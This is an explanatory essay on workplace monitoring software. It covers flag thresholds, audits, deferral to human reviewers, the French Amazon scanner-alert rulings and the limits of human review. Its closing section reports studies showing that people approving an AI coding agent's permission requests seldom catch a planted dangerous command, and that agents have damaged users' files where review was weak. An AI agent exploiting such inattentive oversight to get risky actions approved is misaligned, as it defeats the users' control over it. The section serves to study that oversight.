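With software of a given quality, a company can reduce false alarms only by missing more real cases, so somebody has to decide how the two compare. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard rule, which is to take whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that a worker has done something wrong. Flagging her is a mistake if she is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Leaving her alone has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed case. Flagging is cheaper when

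p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If a false alarm costs the employer 10 in an analyst's time and a missed thief costs it 1,000, the threshold for a flag is a 10 / 1,010 chance of theft, or about 1 per cent. On these figures, the employer should flag somebody who is 98 per cent likely to be innocent. Most of the resulting flags will be wrong, even though the software is working as the employer intended. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

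The employer's calculation leaves out what a wrong flag costs the worker. Suppose it costs her 400, for example through a lost bonus and the stress of an investigation. A false alarm then costs 410 in total, and the threshold rises to 410 / 1,410, or about 29 per cent, even though the software and the thieves are the same.

On the same figures, the company loses 50,000 to its 50 thieves without the software. With the software at its current setting, the company pays 1,990 for false alarms and loses 5,000 to the five thieves the software misses, so it is about 43,000 better off. But adding the 199 innocent workers' losses brings the total to 86,590, so the employer and its honest staff together would be better off without the software. A stricter threshold might change that, but an employer that looks only at its own costs has no reason to try one.

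Counting more people's losses can lower the threshold, which leaves the person under suspicion less protected. When the flags are about harassment, a missed case also harms the victim. If her loss is set at 5,000, the threshold falls to 410 / 6,410, or about 6 per cent.

Elkan points out that costs need not be monetary but must all be measured from the same baseline, which is easy to get wrong. An employer that enters 1,000 as the cost of missing a thief and another 1,000 as the gain from catching one has counted the same money twice, which halves its threshold to 0.5 per cent.

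How much a flag harms the worker depends on what happens next. If the analyst only opens the rota and closes the case, the cashier loses nothing, and a threshold of 1 per cent may be reasonable. The 29 per cent threshold applies to the decision to call her to a meeting, and a company can use both. If an initial check clears 90 per cent of the 199 innocent workers and keeps 90 per cent of the 45 thieves, about 20 innocent workers and 40 thieves remain, and precision rises to 67 per cent.

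This works only if the check brings in new information, such as the rota. The National Research Council notes that doctors screen people with imperfect tests, usually because they have a more accurate test for those who come up positive. It knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph. It advised agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for action against an employee.

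Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, the economists behind prediction by exception, reach a related result with a formal model in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They assume that a designer can make predictions more frequent only by making them less reliable. Under certain conditions, the better people are at spotting hidden reasons not to act on a prediction, the greater the benefit of choosing frequent, unreliable ones. In other words, a low threshold is easier to defend when the people who check the flags are good at it.

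The cost rule also needs a real probability, and many scores are not probabilities. An isolation forest score of 0.76 does not mean a 76 per cent chance of theft. Even a model trained on past cases can greatly overstate the chance of guilt, because developers often train on equal numbers of guilty and innocent examples to include enough guilty ones. Elkan gives a correction for this. Suppose such a model gives a worker a 90 per cent chance of guilt, which is odds of 9 to 1. The example company has 50 thieves and 9,950 honest workers, so the corrected odds are 9 × 50 / 9,950, or about 0.045 to 1. Her real chance of guilt is about 4 per cent, which is above the employer's threshold but far below the threshold that includes her losses.

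A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. *The Science of Rejection* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the usual measures of calibration are the wrong ones for a company, because they average over every score. If the threshold is 1 per cent, correcting a score from 60 per cent to 80 doesn't change whether the case is flagged, but correcting one from 2 per cent to 0.2 does.

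The rule does not easily account for deterrence. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening might discourage spies even with a "friendly" threshold that hardly anyone fails, particularly if employees were unsure where it was set. An employer could use this argument to justify software that catches almost nobody, and to justify keeping the threshold secret, even from honest workers who want to avoid crossing it.

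### What the records leave out

Once a company has fixed its threshold, people rarely look at the cases below it. Agrawal and colleagues would say that the machine has "real authority" over those cases, whoever is formally in charge. In their model, it can be sensible to leave some cases to the machine even where human judgement would have improved the decision, because people who watch fewer kinds of case judge each of them better. However, Agrawal and colleagues assume that people know which cases are safe to leave.

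An employer can estimate precision from flagged cases alone, but it may not know the detection rate, which also depends on how many thieves the software missed. The company in the example has records of 45 confirmed thefts and 199 false alarms, but no record of the five thieves among the 9,756 workers who weren't flagged. If 150 people were stealing and the software still caught only 45, the company would have the same records, but the software would be missing 105 thieves and its detection rate would be 30 per cent instead of 90.

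Polygraph researchers had the same difficulty. The National Research Council concluded that field studies very probably overestimated the test's accuracy, partly because researchers often had no independent way to find out who was lying, and partly because the test could affect how a case ended. Similarly, when monitoring software flags an employee who then confesses under questioning, that counts as a success for the software, but a colleague who did the same thing and was never flagged isn't questioned, so the software's miss isn't counted.

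Reviewers' mistakes can make the figures look better still. If reviewers wrongly uphold a tenth of the false alarms, the company will record 65 of its 244 flags as correct, a precision of 27 per cent, when the true figure is 18 per cent.

These errors persist if the company trains its next model on the reviewers' verdicts. About 20 of the 65 "thieves" in the training data are innocent, and the new model will flag people like them. The data also labels the thieves whom the software missed as honest workers, so the new model will treat their methods as normal. Guards who search mostly at night create a similar loop, except that people, rather than a model, choose where to look.

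Researchers call a model's confident errors "unknown unknowns". Sayin and colleagues suggest that people can help find them, because these errors often share a pattern that a person can describe. For example, a cashier may know that some colleagues process fake refunds using receipts that customers leave behind. These look like any other refund in the till data, so retraining the model on flagged cases will not reveal them.

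### Random audits

The more systematic remedy is to investigate a random sample of the workers the software did not flag. Reviewers should judge these cases by the same standard as the flagged ones, preferably without knowing which are which.

Suppose the company audits 500 of its 9,756 unflagged workers. The audit should find about five thieves if the software missed 105, and probably none if it missed only five. The company can then tell a good system from a bad one, which it could not do from its ordinary records.

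An audit that finds nothing proves less than it seems to, because it takes a large sample to find rare problems. Even if the company had missed 57 thieves, a sample of 500 people would include none of them about one time in twenty. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the company could claim only a detection rate of at least 44 per cent, well short of 90 per cent. To show that it had missed no more than ten thieves, it would have to investigate about 2,500 people and find no thieves among them.

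An employer can save some effort by auditing unflagged workers more heavily where missed cases are likely. For example, it might check one in five of the workers just below the threshold and one in fifty of the rest. Each thief found in the first group then counts as five in the estimate of missed thieves, and each found in the second counts as fifty. The estimate is unbiased as long as every worker has a known chance of selection, though finding a single thief in the second group will change it a lot.

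Audits also produce training data that the old model did not select. Their main drawback is that the company has to investigate people nobody suspects, and some of them will resent it. Telling them they were chosen at random should help. Neither the software nor an audit can detect a theft that leaves no evidence.

### When the software is unsure

Redaction software that passes difficult clauses to a lawyer needs a different kind of threshold. Researchers call the software's ability to withhold an answer a reject option. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for using this option.

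Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1, asking the lawyer counts as a loss of c, and p is the probability that a clause is confidential. The expected loss is 1 − p if the software blacks the clause out, p if it leaves the clause visible, and c if it asks the lawyer. Asking has the lowest expected loss when p lies between c and 1 − c. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the software decides alone when p is above 0.8 or below 0.2. If c is more than 0.5, asking never has the lowest expected loss.

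A system that flags conduct sends the cases with the highest probabilities to a person, whereas Chow's rule sends the middle ones and lets the software act alone at both ends. Chow's rule suits legal clauses, but in a fraud department an analyst would review an employee with a 50 per cent chance of guilt, while the software would lock one with a 97 per cent chance out of the till without any person checking the case.

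Sayin and colleagues say that companies normally deploy machine learning by having the software apply any prediction above a confidence threshold and sending the rest through whatever process they had before. If an error costs K times as much as the old process, and a correct prediction is worth as much as that process costs, the best threshold is (K − 1) / (K + 1). This gives a threshold of 80 per cent when K is 9 and 98 per cent when K is 99. Here too, the result depends on whether K includes the losses of the person who is locked out.

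*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons to withhold an answer, ambiguity and novelty. A clause is ambiguous if similar clauses were confidential in some documents and public in others. It is novel if the training data contained nothing like it. Chow's rule handles ambiguity well because the probability falls in the middle, but for a novel clause the software may produce a meaningless probability of 0.99.

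Developers can add a check for unfamiliar cases, for example by using an anomaly score. A picker's high score might then be a reason to distrust the software's other predictions about her, rather than a reason to put her on a supervisor's list.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which draws on past cases to give each new case a set of plausible labels. If the set contains one label, the software can use it. If it contains several, the case is ambiguous, and if it is empty, the case is probably novel. The method offers a guarantee on errors that does not depend on the shape of the data. But such guarantees generally require new cases to resemble the old ones, so a warehouse that has just changed its stock can't rely on them.

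### Software that takes the reviewer into account

Chow's rule gives every referral the same penalty, as if the lawyer were equally good at every clause. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the software also learns which cases the person handles well or badly. In their example, a program often misdiagnoses a rare skin cancer. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the program should make the prediction even when its confidence is low.

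They tested the idea on data about criminal defendants and hospital patients, with other models standing in for the human decision-makers. In one experiment they made the stand-in unreliable for one group by giving each of its decisions about that group a 30 per cent chance of being reversed. The software learned to refer fewer cases from that group and more from the other. Although the stand-in was less accurate overall than the software, the best results came from using both.

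In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) say the ideal rule is to refer a case when the person is at least as likely as the software to get it right. If the software is 70 per cent sure and the lawyer is right about such clauses 75 per cent of the time, the lawyer should decide. Their method trains the software to predict and to refer together, so that training can focus on what the person does badly. In a test on sorting images with only 2,000 training examples, the combined system was right 70 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for a method that estimated the software's and the expert's confidence separately.

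Another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments is closer to workplace monitoring because it involved flagging offensive messages. A classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false positive rates. The simulated reviewer's gap was only 0.03. When the researchers combined the two by comparing their confidence, the gap rose to 0.449, about double that of the classifier alone. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better on this measure. A system with a fair reviewer can still be unfair, because the result also depends on which cases the software refers to the reviewer.

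These experiments used mostly simulated people. In MIT News' *An automated health care system that understands when to step in*, Sontag said that the team had not yet tested the system with human experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that training with the 2020 method and its extensions may fail to find a perfect division of the cases, even when one exists and the software could represent it. The paper seeks stronger guarantees for choosing among several experts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts who have a backlog, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) with experts whose skill changes over time.

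All these methods require an estimate of how often the human reviewer is right, which is hard to establish when the question is whether a colleague stole. A law firm can have a second lawyer reread a sample of clauses, but in a fraud department the analyst's verdict is often the only answer on record. If the company treats that verdict as the truth, the analyst is right every time by definition, and the software will learn to send every case to the analyst.

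## Scanner alerts in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's French warehouses used much simpler software than these systems. It sent alerts based on fixed time limits that anyone could check, and it did not estimate the chance that a worker had done something wrong. The system is useful to study because inspectors examined it on site, whereas most accounts of monitoring software rely on vendors' manuals. The regulator and the court that reviewed the case also reached opposite conclusions about the same alerts.

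After press reports and complaints from workers, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, investigated Amazon France Logistique, the subsidiary that runs Amazon's French warehouses. In November 2019 its inspectors visited the company's offices and two warehouses, Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar. The two warehouses then had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on the CNIL's decision. Across France, Amazon had 6,200 warehouse employees and 21,000 temporary workers in 2019.

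### From scan to alert

When a worker clocks in, Amazon assigns her to a direct or an indirect task. Direct tasks are receiving, storing, picking and packing goods. For these she carries a scanner that identifies her, gives her instructions and reads barcodes. Indirect tasks include moving bins, checking for process errors and training new staff, and the scanner records only part of that work. If a supervisor asked her to move some bins and nobody changed her assignment in the system, her scanner would stop recording activity while she was still working.

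Each scan creates a record. *Employee monitoring* (2024), CNIL's summary of its decision, explains that Amazon used these records to calculate indicators of each worker's work quality, productivity and inactivity. Amazon counted 43 quality indicators. The legal dispute concerned three indicators in particular.

The first indicator is called "stow machine gun". To stow an item is to put it away in the storage area. The indicator records an error when a worker scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Stowing involves several actions, including scanning the item and its location, so Amazon reasoned that anyone who finished in less time had probably made an inventory error or done something unsafe.

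This indicator has little to do with a worker's overall pace. Scans 1.25 seconds apart would add up to 2,880 an hour, which nobody could sustain. A worker who makes 100 scans an hour averages 36 seconds between them and can still trigger the indicator by making two in quick succession. But the software has to time every scan the worker makes while stowing to detect those two.

The second indicator, "idle time", appears when the scanner of a worker on a direct task records nothing for ten minutes or more. Amazon told the CNIL that this typically happens because a technical problem has stopped the work, the worker has not mastered the task and needs help, or she has taken an unauthorised break that is too long. Only the last is misconduct, but the indicator looks the same in all three cases, so a supervisor has to work out what the worker was doing.

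The third indicator, "latency", covers gaps of one to ten minutes at the start and end of shifts and breaks, which Amazon called critical moments of the day. If a break ends at 10.30 and a worker's first scan is at 10.34, the system records four minutes of latency. Amazon said it needed the indicator because supervisors could not check in person whether thousands of people were at their stations.

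All three are fixed rules, like the limit of 80 items an hour in the earlier warehouse example, and they make no allowance for circumstances. A worker who walks slowly because of a bad knee, or whose station is far from the break room, will probably record more latency than others who leave the break room at the same time.

Supervisors saw idle time as a blue bar on a dashboard. They could also look up a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour, working time and interruptions in scanner use. So supervisors could examine any worker in the same detail, not just those flagged by alerts.

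### From alert to letter

Amazon kept all this information for 31 days, both as raw data and as hourly, daily and weekly statistics. A worker who makes 100 scans an hour in a 35-hour week would leave about 15,500 timed records in that period.

If a worker accumulated too much idle time, or if her weekly performance fell by more than 10 per cent from the week before, Amazon sent her an "awareness letter" to discuss whether she needed retraining. The second rule compares each worker with her own previous week, which is a short baseline. A worker who usually handles 100 items an hour would get a letter if she handled 110 one week and 98 the next, a fall of 11 per cent, even though 98 is close to her usual pace. A worker who slowed down by 5 per cent every week would never trigger the rule, although she would lose a third of her speed in eight weeks.

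Chance alone would produce some letters, and part-timers would again get more of them. If both pickers in the earlier part-time example average 100 items an hour and never change pace, the one who works 36 hours a week will still show a fall of more than 10 per cent in about 3 per cent of weeks, and the one who works nine hours will show one in about 18 per cent. A simple 10 per cent rule does not correct for this, though Amazon may have done so.

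The CNIL found that disciplinary sanctions did follow awareness letters, and that Amazon could retrain a worker after a single day of poor performance. A letter about retraining is a mild response in itself, and retraining may be what a struggling new worker needs. Wolters Kluwer does not say how many letters led to discipline, or how often idle time had an innocent cause. Nobody can calculate the precision of the alerts without those figures.

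The same indicator could therefore bring a worker help and later be used as evidence against her. If her scanner breaks, an idle-time bar can alert a supervisor to replace it, which is useful to everyone. But if the idle time still counts towards her weekly total, she may have to explain it later, and the person who reads her explanation may not be the supervisor who replaced the scanner.

Amazon's "time off task" system in the United States also measured gaps between scans. In 2019 The Verge, an American technology news site, reported on documents describing a system that generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon replied that managers could override it.

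In France, the awareness letter led to a discussion, and somebody still had to decide on any punishment, whereas in the American system described in the documents, the software produced the warning or dismissal first and a manager had to step in to stop it. A worker whose scanner had broken would depend on a manager knowing about the fault and acting in time. Managers' power to override the software is valuable in such a case, but its existence does not show how often they used it.

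### Why the CNIL fined Amazon

The CNIL decided the French case on 27 December 2023 and announced a €32 million fine the following month. Its decision relied mainly on two requirements of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law.

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a legal basis. Amazon relied on its "legitimate interests". An employer can use this basis if it has a genuine interest, needs the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. Article 5 also requires employers to limit personal data to what their purpose requires (data minimisation).

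The CNIL agreed with Amazon that tight delivery constraints and high performance targets could justify a scanner system, and that the company needed precise monitoring for quality and safety. But it considered these three indicators excessive under Article 6.

The CNIL objected to the "stow machine gun" alert because the system monitored storage work to the nearest second and could record an error against a worker for working quickly. According to Wolters Kluwer's report of the decision, employees can expect some monitoring at work but cannot reasonably expect their employer to follow their actions that closely.

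It objected that the idle time and latency indicators might require workers to justify any interruption, even a very short one. It also thought the indicators unnecessary, because Amazon already had many other individual and group measures in real time. This second argument has merit. If a scanner breaks, the number of items its user has scanned in the past hour starts to fall, and a supervisor can see that without a separate measure of idleness. However, the hourly figure would take longer to reveal the problem. After ten minutes without a scan, the figure for a worker who normally scans 100 items an hour would still be about 83.

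In weighing the workers' interests, the CNIL also drew on the French labour code and a 2014 opinion from European data protection regulators. The code allows an employer to restrict workers' rights only if the restriction is proportionate and justified by the nature of the task. Under the opinion, the effects to be weighed include the fear and anxiety that people may feel when they lose control over information about themselves, so the CNIL could treat the pressure of having to explain each pause as a harm in itself, even if no punishment followed.

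The finding on data minimisation concerned the 31 days of stored data. Amazon used this data for several purposes, and the CNIL considered each separately and found that none required every detail of every worker's month. Supervisors could rely on real-time data and a selection of weekly totals to help a struggling worker or move people to a busier task. Weekly statistics for each worker were enough to plan shifts, appraise staff and identify training needs. For example, if somebody kept making the same mistake because of poor training, the weekly assessment would show it.

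The CNIL also found breaches that had little to do with the alerts. Until April 2020, Amazon did not make sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before it collected their scanner data. It also gave staff and visitors too little information about video surveillance. Several users shared one account for the video software, and its password was weak.

In setting the fine, the CNIL considered the scale of the monitoring. It said that the scanners, unlike traditional methods of supervision, covered everything and never stopped, and that they put several thousand people under continuous pressure. It added that this pressure contributed directly to Amazon's profits and gave the company an advantage over other online retailers.

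### Amazon's defence

In a public response, Amazon called the CNIL's conclusions factually incorrect. It argued that warehouse management systems are standard in the industry and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency. On this account, monitoring benefits workers by helping managers balance the workload, for example by moving people from storage to packing when orders peak.

Amazon defended each disputed alert partly on safety grounds. It said the "stow machine gun" alert discouraged haste, so that people had time to inspect each item and to reach and bend safely. It said the idle time alert identified "continued and abnormal failure" in the supply chain, including problems that could put people in danger.

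Amazon's defence of the "stow machine gun" alert is fairly convincing, since a minimum interval between scans does not by itself push anyone to work faster. But supervisors could also see a worker's items per hour on their dashboard, so she had reasons both to hurry and to slow down. The defence of idle time is less complete. In its public statement, Amazon describes the measure as a way to find operational faults, but it had told the CNIL that long unauthorised breaks were one of the typical causes of idle time, and too much idle time could lead to an awareness letter.

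During the proceedings, Amazon offered to stop using stow machine gun, raise the trigger for idle time from 10 minutes to 30 and, according to Wolters Kluwer, cut storage from 31 days to seven. The CNIL still held it responsible for the system in force at the time of the inspections. Amazon appealed in March 2024, according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024).

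### The Conseil d'État's ruling

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on the appeal on 23 December 2025. It overturned the CNIL's findings on all three indicators, upheld the finding on storage and reduced the fine to €15 million. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, reports that the court held that the indicators did not exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required, or intrude excessively on workers' privacy or their right to conditions that respect their health and safety.

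PPC Land, a trade news site, gives a fuller account with translated passages from the ruling. For each indicator, the court's reasoning depended on how rarely the alert appeared:

- Stow machine gun applied to only one of the four direct tasks and appeared only after a "particularly short, possibly abnormal, interval" between two scans. Its purpose was to find and correct errors, and it did not require anyone to work at a particular speed.
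- Idle time was "only issued and processed" after more than ten consecutive minutes without a scan. Shorter pauses did not trigger it, however frequent they were, and it did not govern the breaks that workers are entitled to by law.
- Latency covered only the moments immediately before and after scheduled breaks.

The court did not apply this reasoning to the stored data. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to prove that they comply with data minimisation, and Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days. ACA-Europe's summary also notes that Amazon had kept the indicators without distinguishing between them, even though it used them for various purposes. According to PPC Land, the court considered this serious negligence and held that a company storing so much data for so long could not have been unaware that it was breaking the law.

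Amazon also challenged how the CNIL had set the fine, but the court held that the authority did not have to explain how it arrived at the amount, so it is hard to say how much of the original €32 million was for the alerts. The €17 million reduction gives only a rough idea, because the remaining €15 million also reflects the failures over temporary workers and video surveillance, which Amazon did not contest.

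The court saw no reasonable doubt about the meaning of the GDPR and declined to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, so no ruling binds courts across the EU. A court or regulator in another member state could still agree with the CNIL about similar alerts. Before the appeal was decided, Wolters Kluwer hoped that the CNIL's decision would influence other countries. It praised the CNIL for acting like a labour inspectorate, since employees may hesitate to use their data rights against an employer they depend on for wages. The part of the decision about storage still supports that approach, but regulators now have a weaker precedent for challenging the alerts themselves.

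### What the ten-minute limit changed

The CNIL and the court both accepted that Amazon had a legitimate interest in quality and safety. They differed mainly over which part of the monitoring to weigh against that interest. The CNIL considered the continuous timing that makes an alert possible, and how it feels to work under it, while the court considered the alert itself, which appears only after an unusual gap. If Amazon had shown supervisors a running total of every pause, the court would have found it much harder to call the indicator limited.

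A threshold can therefore help make monitoring lawful as well as save managers time, which affects how an employer might judge its own system. A worker who takes six nine-minute pauses is away from her scanner for 54 minutes without triggering an idle-time alert, while a colleague who pauses once for eleven minutes gets a blue bar. The rule is a poor way to find people who avoid work because it misses the worse case, but the court treated its failure to flag short, frequent pauses as a reason to allow it.

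The CNIL's concern about very short interruptions also depends on when they happen. Its summary describes latency only as a gap of between one and ten minutes. Together with idle time, this suggests that the system flagged every pause longer than a minute. But if latency applied only around breaks and shifts, a six-minute pause in the middle of the morning triggered neither indicator. The concern is more persuasive for a worker who came back from a break two minutes late, because the system recorded even that delay.

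However, the court's argument is weaker where supervisors can see more than the alerts. On the dashboard that Wolters Kluwer describes, they could look up the time of each scan, so a supervisor who already distrusted a worker could find her six-minute pauses even though they were below the ten-minute limit for an alert. Storage limits partly address this by restricting how far back a supervisor can look.

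Shorter storage can also hurt workers. Suppose a worker receives an awareness letter about idle time from ten days earlier, when her scanner kept losing its connection. Under the seven-day limit that Amazon proposed, the detailed records that might support her explanation would already be gone, while the weekly total that counts against her could remain. An employer could avoid this by keeping the records a letter is based on until the worker has had a chance to respond, and deleting everyone else's on time.

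## How well people check what the machine flags

A supervisor in one of Amazon's warehouses could walk over to a worker and see that her scanner was broken, but a fraud analyst at head office usually has only a screen. In the example company of 10,000 workers, one round of checks produces 244 flags, and the analysts have to find the 45 that are right.

Suppose one of the flags concerns the cashier. The analyst must open another system or telephone the shop to get the rota, her manager's instructions or her own explanation. The screen offers him a few options, such as closing the case, asking for more information or forwarding it to the shop manager. These options rarely involve the same effort or risk. Forwarding the case may take one click, while closing it may require a written reason. If he closes it and the cashier later turns out to be a thief, the record will show that he cleared her.

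The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took even a little extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An employer that requires a written reason for closing a flag but not for forwarding it therefore encourages analysts to forward flags.

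Time is the other constraint. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, 244 flags need 61 hours. Two analysts working eight-hour days have under four minutes per flag if they must clear the queue before the next day's flags arrive. If they spend 15 minutes on each, they will check 64 flags and leave 180 unchecked, and a random 64 would include only about 12 of the 45 thieves. They could start with a two-minute look at every case, which would leave time for 31 full checks, but even if that look cleared all 199 innocent workers, 45 cases would still need a full check.

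A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how many reviewers a company needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes two kinds of error that result from it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the analyst upholds the flag on the cashier even though the rota clears her. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An analyst might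 ignore a shop manager's complaint about a worker because the software has never flagged that worker.

In one of Green's examples, London police used live facial recognition to look for wanted people. Officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

Automation bias seems to be weaker among people who know the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers gain by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

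This is good news for an experienced analyst with enough time, but less so for a shop manager who sees one flag a year. Even an expert analyst, if he has only four minutes per flag, has the same reason to hurry as the online workers.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows too many alerts, especially when most of them are false. It leads analysts to dismiss flags on thieves, whereas automation bias leads them to uphold flags on innocent people.

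Whether an analyst tends to dismiss flags or uphold them depends largely on what has worked for him before. When 18 per cent of flags are right, an analyst who dismisses every flag unread will be correct 82 per cent of the time. If 97 per cent were right, he could uphold every flag unread and be correct 97 per cent of the time. Either way, a careful check seldom changes the answer, so he has little reason to keep checking. The design of the screen can strengthen either habit by making one option easier. People also rely more on the machine when the prediction is difficult.

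One analyst can have both habits, accepting any score above 90 and dismissing everything else. An employer can't detect this by counting how many flags the analyst upholds. If the analyst upheld 18 per cent of them at random, the total would look exactly right, but he would have upheld flags against about 37 innocent workers and only 8 thieves.

### Rare offences and long watches

People also find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, writes that it is very difficult to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes. This matters most for a supervisor who watches a live dashboard all day. Prediction by exception relieves people of this watching, but they then depend on the software to flag cases. Cummings reproduces a ten-level scale of automation on which, at level nine, the computer "informs the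 human only if it, the computer, decides to", and at level ten, it acts alone and ignores the human.

An analyst working through a queue of flags still has to find a few real cases among many harmless ones. Psychologists have studied this problem in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

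*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but they did not become reliably worse at telling targets from harmless items. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable difference from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests publication bias may have exaggerated the average.

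Signal detection theory separates the two abilities. If H is the share of real targets that a person reports and F is the share of harmless cases that she wrongly reports, then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that she is better at telling the two apart, and a higher c means that she needs more evidence before she reports a target.

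An analyst who upholds 90 per cent of the flags on thieves and 10 per cent of those on innocent workers has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If the rarity of thieves raises his c to 0.6 and his d′ stays the same, he will uphold 75 per cent of the flags on thieves and 3 per cent of those on innocent workers. Over 244 flags, he will miss about 7 more thieves and clear about 14 more innocent people.

This would be a terrible exchange at an airport, where one missed bomb can kill hundreds of people, but it is much less serious in the company. Using the earlier costs of 1,000 for a missed thief and 410 for a false alarm, including the worker's losses, the extra missed thieves cost about 6,700 and the avoided false alarms save about 5,700.

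The effect was stronger when experimenters told people after every case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there, so they presumably learned to expect nothing. Fraud analysts seldom find out so quickly, so the effect may be weaker for them. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments with the reverse result, in which people sorting items without feedback widened a category as its examples became rarer. Analysts who did this would start treating untidy receipts as suspicious when real theft declined. But the reversal has not appeared reliably in search tasks, and none of these experiments involved personnel files.

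Low prevalence is a bigger problem for random audits of unflagged workers than for reviews of flagged ones. In the example, thieves make up 18 per cent of flagged workers but only about one in 2,000 unflagged workers. People are most likely to miss real cases when they are this rare, and each thief the auditors overlook makes the software look better than it is. Mixing flagged and unflagged cases in one pile reduces this problem because it makes real cases more common.

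### Loss of skill

Green cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote the 1983 paper on industrial operators, for the point that automating parts of a task can make the remaining parts harder and, over time, cause people's skills to deteriorate. The designer Don Norman, quoted by Collins (2017) in *Getting the right human-machine mix*, observes that automation takes over the dull work but tends to stop working when a task becomes too complex, and by then the person has stopped paying attention and needs time to work out what is happening.

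Unlike an operator who rarely has to step in, the analyst handles hundreds of unusual cases, which may build expertise. Cummings argues that a pilot who has responded to many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown thousands of hours without a failure.

The analyst loses contact with ordinary cases. Someone who used to check every shop's refunds by hand would know that returns desks produce high figures and that refunds jump after Christmas. A successor who has seen only flagged cases must rely on the software's baseline to know what is normal, so he is badly placed to notice when the baseline is wrong. The loss may not become apparent for years, until the people who remember the old work have left. The company could slow it by having every analyst spend some time on the random audits.

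### Approving the actions of AI agents

Some of the best recent measurements of how well people check flags come from people who supervise AI agents. A coding agent, for example, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and asks permission before some of these actions. Each request is a flag for the programmer to review.

Automation bias makes a fraud analyst more likely to accept an alert, while alert fatigue makes her more likely to dismiss it. For a programmer approving an agent's actions, both make her more likely to click "allow", either because she trusts the agent or because she wants the interruption to end. Results from agents may therefore make human review look worse than it would be in a fraud department.

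According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. To test how carefully people read them, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

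An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so letting either one block a command would have worked barely better than using the classifier alone. Anthropic sells the product that contains this classifier, and the testers were not protecting their own files. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show whether people or the classifier would wrongly block more safe ones. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that the classifier let 11 per cent of the commands through.

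The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which suggests that they check more carefully when they can understand what they are approving. Most permission requests show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in the products it compared. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not explain the command's effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. A flag that shows only a name and a number likewise gives the reviewer too little information to check it properly.

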